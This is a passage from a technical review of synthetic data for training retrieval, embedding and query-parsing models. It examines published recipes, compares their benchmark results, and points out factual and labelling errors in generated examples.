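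- A page that gives the limit as 80 mg. It resembles the positive document and is certainly less useful, but it contains a false claim.

The closer a negative is to the positive document, the more the retrieval model can learn from it. But a very close negative tends either to answer the query or to differ from the positive document on a fact, which makes the negative false if the positive document is right. Negatives picked from a real collection can also answer the query, a problem Paull faced with the Enron emails. Changed facts are mostly a problem with generated negatives, because the generator can change a fact just to produce a negative.

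For translations, Wang and colleagues ask the generator to write a sentence, a good translation and a bad one that is fluent but contains an error, such as a wrong keyword or number. In their sample, the bad translation of an Uzbek sentence about making a grape cake is "I am going to bake a strawberry pie today." This is a sensible use of errors, since the bad translation is correctly labeled as bad.

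Training a retrieval model pushes the 80 mg page away from the query, which is the right direction. But the two pages differ in little except a number, so the model can reduce the loss only by becoming more sensitive to numbers in general or by memorising that Tarvexil goes with 40. Neither teaches it to recognise false doses in general. The page could do more harm if someone dropped the labels and trained a chatbot on the documents, because it would then look like any other text.

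### What the retrieval scores show

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. The scores below are average nDCG@10 over 15 BEIR datasets. Wang and colleagues report four of these averages. The fifth, for labelled data alone, is the mean of their scores for the individual datasets.

| Training data | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
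| Synthetic only | 46.9 |
| MS MARCO only | 54.4 |
| Synthetic and MS MARCO | 52.2 |
| All 13 labelled datasets, no synthetic data | 52.8 |
| All 13 labelled datasets and synthetic data | 56.9 |

A score of 46.9 is impressive for a model trained without human labels, and it beats Contriever's 41.9. But the model trained only on MS MARCO scored 7.5 points higher, which suggests that it learned something about search from real queries with human labels that the invented examples didn't provide.

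Part of the gap arises because MS MARCO is also one of the 15 test datasets. Adding its training examples to the synthetic ones raised the score on that test from 25.7 to 45.0, which accounts for about 1.3 of the 5.3 points between 46.9 and 52.2. The full mixture also includes training data for several other tests, such as HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The HotpotQA score rose from 48.1 with synthetic data alone to 64.0 with MS MARCO added and 75.7 with the full mixture. Human labels didn't help on every test. On SCIDOCS, where the model has to find the papers that a given paper cites, the score fell from 20.6 with synthetic data alone to 16.3 with the full mixture.

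Adding synthetic data also had an inconsistent effect on retrieval. It lowered the retrieval score by 2.2 points when MS MARCO was the only labelled dataset, but raised it by about 4 points when the team used all 13. The benefit was clearer for other uses of embeddings, such as classification, where adding it to MS MARCO raised the score from 71.6 to 78.3.

These figures don't measure how much false content mattered. The invented documents may be too tidy, their queries may differ from what people type, or some labels may be wrong. False claims could also contribute, although the contrastive loss gives them few ways to do so. Separating these causes would require correcting the errors and training again, which Wang and colleagues didn't try.

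### Personas in the list of tasks

*KaLM-Embedding* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) followed this recipe with an open model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and added personas from Persona Hub. This produced 550,000 examples with 40,000 different instructions, or about 14 examples per instruction. Wang and colleagues had about 3, so the personas didn't lead to a longer list of tasks.

For retrieval, the generator gets a persona only in the first step, when it invents the task. Hu and colleagues left personas out of the second step to avoid conflicting roles between the two steps. A paediatric nurse persona might lead to a task about finding guidelines on children's injections, but the generator then writes the query and documents without that persona. This makes the persona less likely to add unwanted details to the query, as could happen with the Tarvexil leaflet in the Qwen3 recipe. It doesn't make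 the documents more reliable, because the generator still writes them from memory.

The developers also filter their fine-tuning data. For each query, an existing retrieval model ranks all the documents in the dataset, and the developers drop the example if its positive document isn't in the top 50. This removes queries that have little to do with their documents and queries so broad that hundreds of documents fit. It can't remove a page that wrongly gives Tarvexil's limit as 80 mg, because that page would rank near the top. The filter had only a small effect even on search quality. Without it, the English MTEB score fell from 64.94 to 64.19, while the Chinese score rose from 64.13 to 64.25. Hu and colleagues ran similar tests for three other parts of their method, but not for the synthetic data or the personas.

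*KaLM-Embedding-V2* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the successor model, uses persona-based data of the same size and design. It also changes the loss so that difficult examples count for more. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the positive document's share of the total score and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1, an example with p = 0.92 gets a weight of 0.08, and one with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, about six times as much.

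This helps on average, since removing it lowered the English score from 69.33 to 68.70. But an example can be difficult because its label is wrong. If the "hard negative" answers the query, a good model will give it a high score, p will be low, and the faulty example will get extra weight. Zhao and colleagues partly offset this in a later stage, in which the model also learns to imitate the similarity scores of a larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The larger model can give a mislabelled negative a high score, which reduces the effect of the wrong label. But that model also trained on generated pairs, so it may pass on some of its mistakes.

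### Real and invented documents side by side

Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIR*, wanted a retrieval model for questions that need reasoning, where a useful document may share few words with the query. The generator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, produced two kinds of data for them:

- 244,970 examples with long queries of 300 to 2,000 words, for which the generator also invented the positive document
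- 100,521 examples with hard queries written for real documents, which serve as the positive documents

The second kind started from documents in BRIGHT, a benchmark of reasoning-heavy searches in 12 subjects. Documents that a classifier rated low for educational value were removed first. The generator then had to consider background knowledge and realistic problems before writing a question that makes sense without the document.

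The generator wrote all the hard negatives, even when the positive document was real. Shao and colleagues did not take negatives from a collection because existing retrieval models are bad at these queries, so their top results make poor negatives. Also, when any helpful background document counts as relevant, another document from the same collection is quite likely to be relevant too. At first they asked for the query and the negative in the same reply, but the negatives came out short and easy, so they requested the negative in a separate turn, with the finished query and positive document included in the prompt.

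That should produce closer negatives, with the risks already described. It also means that in the second kind of data, a person wrote the positive document and a language model wrote the negative. A retrieval model could therefore lower its loss a little by learning to prefer human prose, regardless of content. It is unknown whether this happened.

The comparison of training mixtures includes both real and invented documents. With public data alone, the model scored 19.6 on BRIGHT. Adding the hard queries for real documents raised this to 20.9, adding the long queries with invented documents raised it to 23.2, and adding both raised it to 24.4. The examples with invented documents helped more, but their queries were also much longer, which may explain the difference, since BRIGHT's queries average 194 tokens against about 20 in MS MARCO. The results still show that a retrieval model can benefit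 from documents that nobody checked for truth.

The training data for Promptriever, a retrieval model that accepts detailed instructions about what counts as relevant, combines real queries with generated documents. According to Shen and Macdonald (2026), in *GEM*, its developers made about 500,000 examples by adding such instructions to MS MARCO queries and having GPT-4 write documents to match. An instruction might exclude documents that are otherwise on topic, so the generator can write a close negative without changing a fact. For example, a page on adult doses of Tarvexil is a proper negative if the user wants only doses for children.

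### An example document against hallucination

Shen and Macdonald, at the University of Glasgow, reused queries from both projects for GEM, a model that writes a short analysis of a query before computing its embedding. Their recipe has more checks than the others:

1. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, writes eight analyses of each query. Each one describes what the user wants and what makes a document relevant.
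2. The same model reads each analysis with the query's original positive document and answers yes or no to whether the document is still relevant. The developers pick one of the analyses that pass at random, and drop the query if none do.
3. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes a new positive document and a new hard negative from the analysis. The prompt for the negative calls for a document that either misses the user's intent or fails some of the requirements.
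4. The yes-or-no check runs again on the new documents.

Promptriever's instruction-based examples skip the third step because they already have generated documents.

In half of the prompts in the third step, the developers include a document from the original example, partly for variety and partly to limit hallucination. The other half contain no document. Even when a document is included, the grounding is weak, because the developers tell the generator that it can write in a similar style to the example but not that it should take its facts from there.

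The generator is also far smaller than GPT-4. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise trained 8-billion-parameter models to write embedding data in *Little Giants*, a follow-up whose team includes some of the original Microsoft researchers, because GPT-4 is expensive at this scale. Small models generally store fewer facts, so using them to save money may well lead to more false claims in documents written from memory.

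The checks in these recipes cover format, duplication, relevance and the quality of source documents:

| Recipe | Positive documents in the synthetic data | Checks the developers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Invented | Correct format, no exact duplicates |
| Hu and colleagues | Invented | Positive document among the top 50 results for its query |
| Shao and colleagues | Invented for long queries, real for hard queries | Educational value of the real documents |
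| Shen and Macdonald | Mostly invented, half of the new ones with an example in the prompt | A language model's yes or no on relevance |

None of them compares a generated document with the facts, so false content can get through, as an example printed by Shen and Macdonald shows. The query, from MS MARCO, is "what is the largest lake in oklahoma". In the analysis, this becomes a question about the largest *natural* lake, with a warning against confusing it with man-made reservoirs, but the answer given is Lake Eufaula, which is a reservoir. The generated positive document also calls Lake Eufaula the state's largest natural lake and places it across the "Oklahoma-Georgia border".

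Lake Eufaula is a reservoir behind a dam completed in 1964. Oklahoma and Georgia don't share a border. The generated text probably combines two lakes, since another reservoir known as Lake Eufaula lies between Alabama and Georgia. The stated area, about 102,000 acres, is right for the one in Oklahoma. The hard negative correctly describes Lake Pontchartrain in Louisiana as a brackish lagoon of about 630 square miles.

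Both labels here are correct, even though the positive document is false and the negative one is true. Lake Eufaula is the largest lake in Oklahoma, so only the false document answers the original query. The relevance check is unlikely to catch the errors, because it compares the document with an analysis that already contains the main error. A truthful document about a natural lake, which the analysis calls for, would have to describe a much smaller one. Oklahoma's largest oxbow lake, a cut-off bend of a river, covers 272 acres.

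The analysis deserves more attention than the documents in this recipe, because GEM learns to write analyses as well as to compute embeddings. A second loss, with a tenth of the weight of the contrastive one, trains the model to reproduce the analysis word by word, including the mistake about the natural lake. The model wrote the analysis itself before training, so it probably learns little new from it, but training reinforces the error.

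Training on the generated documents improved search quality. GEM scored 29.1 on BRIGHT with them and 25.8 with the original documents. Shen and Macdonald write that hallucinations in the generated documents are inevitable and that they didn't investigate whether these hallucinations bias retrieval.

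## Training comparisons: what synthetic examples add to retrieval

GEM's score rose when Shen and Macdonald trained it on generated documents, although at least one of those documents was badly wrong. In a training comparison like this, if only the data changes, any difference in scores must come from the data or from random variation between training runs. But something else usually changes too, most often the number of examples. Wang and colleagues and the Qwen3 team also added or removed all their synthetic data at once, so we can't tell from their scores which part of it helped.

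### Rebuilding the invented examples

Wang and colleagues' generated data wasn't public, so Springer, Adlakha and colleagues rebuilt it with open models, using the same two-step recipe (*Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders*, 2025). Llama-3.1-70B wrote 490,991 examples and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 478,247. The team added each set to about 1.5 million public examples and trained three models. The table gives the average over all 56 MTEB datasets, with the average for the 15 retrieval datasets in brackets.

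| Model trained | Public data only | With data from the 8B generator | With data from the 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 58.3 (48.2) | 63.4 (54.1) | 63.3 (54.4) |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 63.1 (54.7) | 65.0 (56.5) | 65.5 (57.1) |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 65.4 (58.7) | 66.6 (59.1) | 66.9 (58.2) |

Synthetic data raised the overall score in every comparison, but models that scored higher without it gained less. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the best of the three models, half a million synthetic examples from the larger generator raised the overall score by 1.5 points but lowered the retrieval score by 0.5. The improvement came from other embedding tasks, such as clustering (46.8 to 50.5) and sentence similarity (83.7 to 85.7).

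The models trained with synthetic data had about a third more training examples. Some of their advantage may come from the larger number of examples, and adding the same number of human-written ones might have given that benefit too.

### Sixteen mixtures

To find out which examples helped, Springer and colleagues took four of the six groups in the recipe and named them by query and document length: short-long, long-short, short-short and long-long. Short-long examples are ordinary search, and long-short examples are mostly classification, with a label such as "high risk" in place of the document.

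Each group can be in the training data or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 mixtures. The team trained a model on each mixture, always together with the public data, and calculated the influence of each group S:

influence(S) = mean score of the 8 models trained with S − mean score of the 8 models trained without S

The other three groups appear equally often in the mixtures with S and those without it, so their average effects cancel out. This comparison is more informative than removing S from the full mixture, which would show its effect only when the other three are present.

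These are the results for Mistral-7B v0.2 and the larger generator:

- Long-short examples raised classification by 6.65 points and clustering by 1.19.
- Short-long examples raised reranking, which means sorting a short list of candidates, by 0.27 points. They lowered sentence similarity by 1.34.
- Short-short examples brought no statistically significant improvement in any of MTEB's seven kinds of task.

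Long-short examples improved clustering on average, but the improvement was significant on only 2 of the 11 clustering datasets. The synthetic data produced no significant improvement on most MTEB datasets.

The 6.65-point difference is surprising because adding all the synthetic data raised the same model's classification score by only 1.6 points, from 76.7 to 78.3. The most likely explanation is that the other groups lower classification scores when used without the long-short examples, which offset the loss. If so, leaving out one kind of example can make a synthetic dataset harmful for some uses.

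A group with no significant result may still have produced a small gain, which would be hard to detect with eight models on each side and the other groups adding to the spread of their scores. The short-short group may have done little because it was small: it had 19,932 examples, compared with 153,934 in the short-long group. Some of the significant results may also be due to chance. Testing four groups on 56 datasets at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 11 significant results even if the data had no effect.

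### A generator that revises its instructions

Lyu and colleagues' system, SYNTRA, writes queries for real documents and adapts its own instructions to each search task. It works in five steps:

1. The user supplies a collection of documents and about five pairs of a query and a relevant document. A language model infers from these what users ask for and what counts as relevant.
2. For a few sample documents, the model lists things that somebody could ask about and ways in which the queries could differ. A checking model looks for items that the document doesn't support, and its feedback goes into the instructions.
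3. The generator writes trial queries. The checking model scores them from 0 to 3 for how natural they are and how well they fit the task. If the score is below 2, a model rewrites the instructions and the generator tries again.
4. A labelling model judges the user's example pairs. If it fails to mark every pair as relevant, a model analyses the errors and rewrites the criteria.
5. The instructions no longer change. A cheaper model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses them to write and label queries for up to 10,000 documents.

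Steps 2 to 4 allow three attempts each. After the third, SYNTRA keeps the latest instructions even if they failed the check.

In the last step, SYNTRA searches the whole collection with each new query and labels the top results. The document used to generate the query has to pass the same test as the others. This could fix the mistake in the Tarvexil example, where a paediatric nurse asks about children's doses but the source leaflet covers only adults. If the labelling model judged correctly, it would label the leaflet a hard negative and a page on children's doses the positive document.

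An example from FiQA, a set of questions about personal finance, shows what the revisions change. One document explains why the bank PNC pays new customers $100. With the first version of the instructions, the generator wrote a query that already contained the document's explanation, that PNC expects to earn more than $100 from each customer. With the third version, it wrote "why is pnc giving $100 just for opening an account", which someone who hadn't read the document might well type.

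Lyu and colleagues compared the first and final instructions on six tasks, and the final ones produced better models on all six. On FiQA and on NFCorpus, which pairs everyday health questions with medical abstracts, models trained with the first instructions scored below a model trained on MS MARCO. Synthetic queries written for a task's own documents can therefore be worse training data than real queries about other topics. Revising the instructions raised scores by 23.1% on FiQA and 45.0% on NFCorpus, enough to beat the MS MARCO model on both.

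The automatic revisions also beat a person's revisions on four of the six tasks and did about as well on a fifth. The person's revisions did better on the sixth, matching maths problems to theorems. That person was one of the researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how a specialist in finance or medicine would have done.

### Generated queries against other queries

On 23 tasks, every model trained on SYNTRA's data beat the MS MARCO model. But the SYNTRA models had also trained on documents from the collection used in the test, so these results don't show that generated queries are better than human ones. The matched comparison with Bing queries removes this advantage. In that comparison, training on generated queries gave higher scores on both BEIR (42.87 to 42.18) and NanoBEIR (55.51 to 54.53), a reduced version with about 50 queries per dataset.

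These leads are small, and the comparison may slightly favour the generated queries. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote those queries and labelled both sets, and a model's own queries may be easier for it to label.

Lyu and colleagues ran similar comparisons on four specialised tasks. The comparison queries came from the tasks' official training sets or from another synthetic dataset, ReasonEmbed.

| Task | Rival queries | SYNTRA queries |
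|---|---|---|
| Finding similar solved problems (TheoremQA) | 25.5 | 32.9 |
| Finding the theorem for a problem (TheoremQA) | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| Finding Python code (CosQA) | 34.9 | 35.6 |
| Finding a database command (Text2SQL) | 63.0 | 62.2 |

SYNTRA's one large win over ReasonEmbed came on a task where it also had more training records (9,006 against 5,873), so the queries may not explain the whole difference. On the other three tasks, the two sources score within a point of each other.

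### How often people agreed with the labels

To check SYNTRA's labels, seven annotators rated 150 query-document pairs. The labelling model agreed with the majority of annotators on whether the document was relevant in 91.3% of cases. When it also had to separate hard negatives from easy ones, which are clearly unrelated to the query, agreement fell to 68.7%.

| Model's label | Annotators: positive | Annotators: hard negative | Annotators: easy negative |
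|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| Hard negative | 8 | 50 | 2 |
| Easy negative | 0 | 32 | 31 |

Of the 47 disagreements, 34 were about whether a negative was hard or easy. These do little harm, since an irrelevant document is a correct negative either way. The more serious errors are the 8 documents that the model labeled hard negatives but the annotators judged relevant. They make up 13% of the model's hard negatives, and training would push each document away from a query that the document answers. The annotators also rejected 5 of the model's 27 positives.

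The sample covers only three tasks, and three of the seven annotators co-wrote the study. The annotators judged relevance, so a document with a false dosage could have counted as a perfect positive.

### Several queries for one document

SYNTRA's models improved by 3.6% on a code task and 17.5% on medical questions when the generator wrote four queries per document instead of one. But the extra queries also added training data, so this comparison doesn't separate variety from quantity. In *Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval*, Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026) separated them by having GPT-4o-mini write the same number of queries for the same 8,000 MS MARCO documents with two different prompts. One prompt asked for rewordings of a single question. The other asked for "what", "how" and "why" questions, keywords, statements and comparisons, each about different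 information in the document. A paraphrase detector flagged about half of the query pairs from the first prompt and 4% from the second.

The table gives nDCG@10 for Contriever after training with five queries per document. TREC-DL consists of web searches over MS MARCO passages, so it is closest to the training data. Multi-hop questions require facts from several places.

| Test | Same question reworded | Different questions |
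|---|---|---|
| TREC-DL | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| BEIR, 14 datasets | 41.2 | 40.7 |
| BRIGHT | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Multi-hop, 4 datasets | 51.6 | 54.4 |

Varied queries improved results on the harder and less familiar tests but lowered the score on ordinary web search by six points. Among the multi-hop datasets, they raised the score by 9.9 points on NovelHopQA, which has questions about novels, but lowered it by 3.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

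Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the test queries, which they measure by counting each query's distinct content words, leaving out common words such as "the". NovelHopQA queries average 11.6 of these words, and 2WikiMultihopQA queries average 6.3. The correlation between this count and the benefit of variety was about 0.95 or higher in all 14 comparisons.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each has only four data points, one for each multi-hop dataset. Two of the four have almost the same count, 8.60 and 8.64. NovelHopQA is also the only one about novels, so something else about novels could explain its large gain. The BEIR results offer some further support. Going from one varied query per document to 20 raised the score on ArguAna from 44.0 to 56.1 but lowered it on FEVER from 67.2 to 55.0. ArguAna queries are whole arguments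 with about 82 content words, while FEVER queries are short claims with about five.

Wrong labels may explain part of the loss on simple queries. Feng and colleagues paired every query with its source document without checking whether the document answered it. One printed example is a passage about Results-Based Accountability (RBA), a method for improving community programmes. Its 20 queries include "How does RBA compare to traditional methods?", but the printed part of the passage makes no such comparison. A generator that must write 20 different queries for a short passage will probably write more queries that the passage doesn't answer than one that writes a single query. On TREC-DL, the score fell from 51.5 with one varied query per document to 44.4 with 20. Nobody has tested how much of this drop comes from unanswerable queries.

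Feng and colleagues also trained Contriever on 80,000 documents, once with human queries and once with one generated query per document. On BEIR, the generated queries gave the higher score, 41.4 to 40.4, much as SYNTRA's did. But on TREC-DL, the human queries gave the higher score, 57.5 to 52.9. So generated queries can match real ones on average across many kinds of search and still be clearly worse for the kind of search the real queries came from.

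*Learning to Select* (2026) found a different pattern with an add-on that predicts which numbers in an embedding matter most for a given query. Training the add-on on generated queries achieved much of the gain from human labels on MS MARCO, but very little of it on the scientific collections SciFact and NFCorpus. SYNTRA's first instructions also failed on NFCorpus, and revising them helped most there, so a generic prompt may produce the wrong kind of query for that collection.

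### Changing only the generator

Gwon, Jedidi and Lin (2025), in *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training*, kept the recipe the same but varied the model that writes the queries, using ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a few real examples from the target task and wrote eight queries per document, for up to 100,000 documents from each of seven BEIR datasets. The team then trained Contriever on the unfiltered queries.

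| Training of Contriever | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.9 |
| MS MARCO | 42.8 |
| Queries from the smallest generator (1 billion parameters) | 39.6 |
| Queries from the other nine generators | 43.7 to 46.2 |

Google's original Promptagator used a 137-billion-parameter generator and scored 44.7 without filtering, but it also used a different retrieval model and, for some tasks, more documents. Above about 3 billion parameters, a larger generator brought no clear benefit.

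Training on synthetic queries lowered scores on some datasets, which the averages don't show. Contriever's score on FiQA fell from 24.5 to 20.9 after training on queries from the smallest generator. Generator size doesn't fully explain these drops, because training on queries from a 12-billion-parameter model in the same family lowered the SCIDOCS score from 14.9 to 11.7.

Gwon and colleagues also tested whether queries that look better make better training data. For two datasets, Llama-3.3-70B rated the relevance of the generated queries to their documents from 0 to 3. Overall, these ratings had no correlation with the trained models' scores. With the default settings for random sampling, the correlation was negative, at −0.48. The team suggests two reasons:

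- The eight queries for a document may all be good but nearly identical.
- The rating model may give high scores to irrelevant queries because they share so many words with the document.

Both datasets are small, so this result may not hold elsewhere. But it casts doubt on the common practice of keeping the examples that a language model rates as relevant.

### False content behind a good score

A training comparison can show that one dataset produces a better retrieval model than another, at least on the tests used, but not that the better dataset is more accurate. The benchmark's documents come from a separate collection, so a false sentence in a training document lowers the score only if training on it changes the model's embeddings enough to alter how the benchmark's documents are ranked.

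In SYNTRA and the studies by Feng et al. and Gwon et al., the generator wrote only queries, so their scores can't be used to evaluate invented documents. Springer et al. trained on invented documents, and the few samples they print contain several errors.

One query is for documentaries about the health effects of microplastics. The 70B generator's positive document describes *The Devil We Know*, a real film from 2018, as a history of plastics and their effects on health. The film is actually about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, and what the manufacturer DuPont may have been responsible for.

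A sample from the 8B generator has a wrong label and a doubtful source. The task is to find views that dispute the psychological benefits of meditation, but the positive document praises meditation. The hard negative reports that excessive exercise can worsen anxiety and depression, and cites "Kvam et al., 2016" in the *Journal of Behavioral Addictions*. *Exercise as a treatment for depression* (Kvam, Kleppe and colleagues, 2016) appeared in the *Journal of Affective Disorders* and combined the results of trials that used exercise to treat depression. The generator probably attached a real name and year to the wrong journal and finding.

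A handful of samples is too few to estimate an error rate, but the 8B generator probably made more factual errors than the much larger 70B one. If those errors had much effect on the score, training on its data should have led to a clearly lower score, but the overall scores differed by at most half a point across the three models.

Even blank documents seem to have had little effect. *Linear-Time and Constant-Memory Text Embeddings Based on Recurrent Language Models* (2026) reused the 70B generator's data and reports that 15,726 triples had an empty query, positive document or negative, which is 3.2% of the synthetic examples and 10% of the short-short group. After removing them, the team trained Mistral-7B v0.1 to an MTEB score of 65.7. Springer and colleagues, who presumably trained with the blank texts included, had reported 65.5. The two teams' training methods also differed in other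 ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blanks. But if thousands of missing texts can have no noticeable effect on the average score, a wrong date or an invented source in an otherwise relevant document is even less likely to affect it noticeably.

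## An audit of generated queries against the requests behind them

Errors in generated queries are easiest to count when the generator writes each query from a precise request, because a checker can then compare the two item by item. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, made this comparison for car search. Four of the five researchers work at Autotrader UK, the online car marketplace that funded the study and provided the data.

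Each request is a list of fields and values, such as a make, a model and a maximum price, taken from searches on the marketplace. The full scheme has 47 fields, and some have a direction. A price limit can be a minimum or a maximum, and results can be sorted by lowest or highest price first. Small words such as "under", "from" and "lowest" express the direction in a query.

The generator turns a request into a query. The team then trained parsers, models that turn a query back into fields and values so that an ordinary database can find the cars. Unfaithful queries affect a parser more directly than a retrieval model because the parser learns to output the request itself. If a generated query leaves out the price limit, the parser learns to produce a limit that isn't in the query.

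### Nine prompt styles

Six generators wrote 118,098 queries. Three were commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three were open models from DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. Each generator wrote queries for its requests in nine styles. The plain prompt contains only the request and an instruction to write a faithful shopper's query. The other prompts add one or more of these elements:

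- Personality: a program draws each of five traits as high, low or neutral, and every trait that isn't neutral adds a short instruction about wording. Agreeableness affects politeness, for example, and neuroticism affects how tentative the query sounds.
- Adjectives: the prompt suggests loose descriptions such as "sleek" or "decent", with a rule that they must suit the car.
- Syntax: the prompt asks for a grammatical form, most often a noun phrase (40% of the time) or bare keywords (22%). The proportions come from an earlier study of real web queries.
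- Demographics: the prompt describes a person from a British postcode area with 3 to 15 characteristics, such as age band, income and shopping habits.

Personality, adjectives and syntax can each be on or off, which gives 2³ = 8 styles including the plain prompt. A prompt with only demographics is the ninth. Only the demographic prompt describes a person the way Persona Hub does. The personality prompt affects the writing style but contains no facts about the writer that could end up in the query.

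### Gains on human queries

The team trained a separate parser on each style, always with 10,910 queries, and tested it on 1,214 queries written by people. The score was F1, which combines two measures:

precision P = correct field–value pairs returned / all pairs returned

recall R = correct field–value pairs returned / all pairs in the request

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the query is "Ford Fiesta under £8,000" and the parser returns the make, the model, a *minimum* price of £8,000 and petrol as the fuel. Two of its four pairs are correct, so precision is 0.5. It found two of the three pairs in the request, so recall is 0.67. F1 is then 0.57, or 57 on a scale of 0 to 100.

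The plain prompt led to the worst parser, with an F1 of 76.0. The other eight parsers scored between 76.9 and 79.6. Adding personality traits to the plain prompt raised F1 by 2.0 points. Adding them to a prompt with adjectives raised it by 1.7, to one with syntax by 2.1, and to one with both by 1.1. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. On average, adjectives added 1.3 points and syntax 0.8. The gains overlap. The parser trained on all three elements was not reliably better than one trained on a mixture of all nine styles.

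The extra instructions helped on this test, but it is less clear why. Ventirozos and colleagues didn't compare them with neutral text of the same length, and Kambhatla and colleagues had found that length can matter more than a persona's details. Personality instructions made queries 3.4 words longer on average.

The test queries are also unusual, because only nine people wrote them and 87% are responses to a scenario card written by another language model. The parsers scored between 80 and 83 on these responses, but only 52 to 55 on the 156 queries that people wrote freely before filling in the search form themselves. Personality still helped on the freely written queries in three of the four comparisons. The team never scored the parsers on real Autotrader queries, which average 4.8 words, compared with 14.3 in the human test set and 17.6 in the generated data.

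### The queries that every parser missed

The team ran 30 parsers on 9,000 generated queries that none of them had trained on. There were three parsers for each of the nine styles and three for the mixture, each trained on a different sample. For 927 of the queries, no parser recovered the full request. Some of these queries may be faithful to the request but hard to parse. In others, the generator may have departed from the request, so the expected answer isn't in the text.

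Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each of the 927 queries was faithful to its request. They saw only the request and the query. By majority vote, they labelled 345 queries (37%) unfaithful.

| Prompt style | Parser F1 | Missed by every parser | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 78.0 | 85 | 24 (28%) |
| Plain | 76.0 | 73 | 23 (32%) |
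| Adjectives | 77.7 | 72 | 24 (33%) |
| Personality and adjectives | 79.4 | 82 | 30 (37%) |
| Demographics | 79.2 | 129 | 48 (37%) |
| Syntax | 76.9 | 127 | 48 (38%) |
| Adjectives and syntax | 78.6 | 116 | 46 (40%) |
| Personality and syntax | 79.1 | 120 | 50 (42%) |
| All three | 79.6 | 123 | 52 (42%) |

Choosing a prompt by parser F1 alone would have selected the style with the highest share of queries flagged as unfaithful. The plain prompt had the lowest F1 and one of the lowest shares of unfaithful queries.

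The difference between 28% and 42% is less certain than it looks, because it compares the highest and lowest of nine small groups. The counts show a clearer pattern. Within each generator, every style used the same requests, and each style supplied about 1,000 of the 9,000 queries. Excluding the demographic style, the judges flagged 101 queries in the four styles without syntax instructions (plain, personality, adjectives, and personality with adjectives) and 196 in the same four styles with syntax instructions added. Syntax instructions also make queries harder to parse, which brings more of them into the audit, so part of this increase may come from detection.

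### Dropped, added and reversed constraints

The judges gave a short reason for each verdict. Ventirozos and colleagues searched the 948 reasons for unfaithful verdicts for phrases such as "omits", "adds" and "reverses". Dropped constraints appeared in 57% of the reasons, additions in 16% and reversed directions in 7%. These figures are rough. A reason could match several categories, but the shares add up to only 80%, so at least a fifth of the reasons matched none.

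One of the researchers also checked 100 of the 927 queries by hand and found 25 unfaithful ones. Fifteen left something out, usually the sort order or the search radius. Nine changed a value, and five of those reversed a direction. The remaining case was an ambiguous number. Omissions were the most common error in both the hand check and the keyword search, but additions outnumbered reversals only in the keyword search.

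A single word can reverse the meaning of a request. One request had a minimum price of £500, but the generator wrote "under £500". A parser trained on this pair would learn that "under" can introduce a minimum. In another case, a request to sort by price from high to low became "lowest to highest". Nearly all the reversals came from the DeepSeek and Tencent models.

The most common additions widened a choice, as when a request for five doors became "3 or 5 doors". The demographic prompt also caused details of the persona to appear in the query. From a request with no location or price, Gemini wrote "cheapest Volvo XC40 SUV 2018 or newer within 30 miles of Doncaster". The persona lived in Doncaster and preferred low prices.

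The prompt makes this mistake easy because it names the persona's location and asks for a query that reflects the person's background and priorities. A buyer in Doncaster might well search near Doncaster. The paediatric nurse in the Tarvexil example poses the same risk, which Hu and colleagues avoided by leaving the persona out of the step that writes the query. Ventirozos and colleagues don't count leakage separately, so its frequency is unknown.

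### Why telegraphic phrasing loses "under"

For bare keywords, the prompt includes an instruction to leave out stop words, the short, common words that search engines traditionally ignore. Lists of stop words often include prepositions such as "under" and "within", which matter more than "the" or "of" in a car search because they connect a number to its field. For example, an invented request for a Ford Focus with a maximum price of £8,000 and a mileage of at most 40,000 might become "Ford Focus £8,000 40,000 miles". A reader can guess that both numbers are maximums, but the query no longer specifies this. A sort order is even easier to lose, because it disappears entirely if a word such as "cheapest" is left out.

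The audit results fit this explanation. Among the missed queries written with syntax instructions, the judges flagged 43% of the noun phrases and 42% of the keyword queries, but only 26% of the noun phrases with a prepositional phrase, a form that keeps words like "under". That last form had only 35 queries, so its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 42%.

Syntax instructions were also the only element that made the generated queries more like real Autotrader traffic in every comparison. The team measured similarity by comparing the overall distributions of the queries' embeddings. Real queries contain few small words, and 83% have none that express a direction or limit. But most real queries are lookups such as "BMW 330i", which don't need such words. The generated requests contain about six constraints on average, so a generator that copies the grammar of a lookup has to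 fit them into a form people mostly use for one or two.

### Checking the judges on 100 cases

The hand check also shows how far to trust the judges. The researcher found 25 unfaithful queries among the 100, and the judges had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.60 against those labels. The full result follows from these three numbers:

1. A recall of 0.96 means that the judges caught 0.96 × 25 = 24 of the unfaithful queries and missed 1.
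2. A precision of 0.60 means that those 24 were 60% of everything they flagged. They therefore flagged 24 / 0.60 = 40 queries, of which 16 were false alarms.
3. The other 100 − 24 − 1 − 16 = 59 queries were faithful, and the judges passed them.

| | Judges: unfaithful | Judges: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher: unfaithful | 24 | 1 |
| Researcher: faithful | 16 | 59 |

The judges and the researcher agreed on 24 + 59 = 83 cases, which matches the reported 83%.

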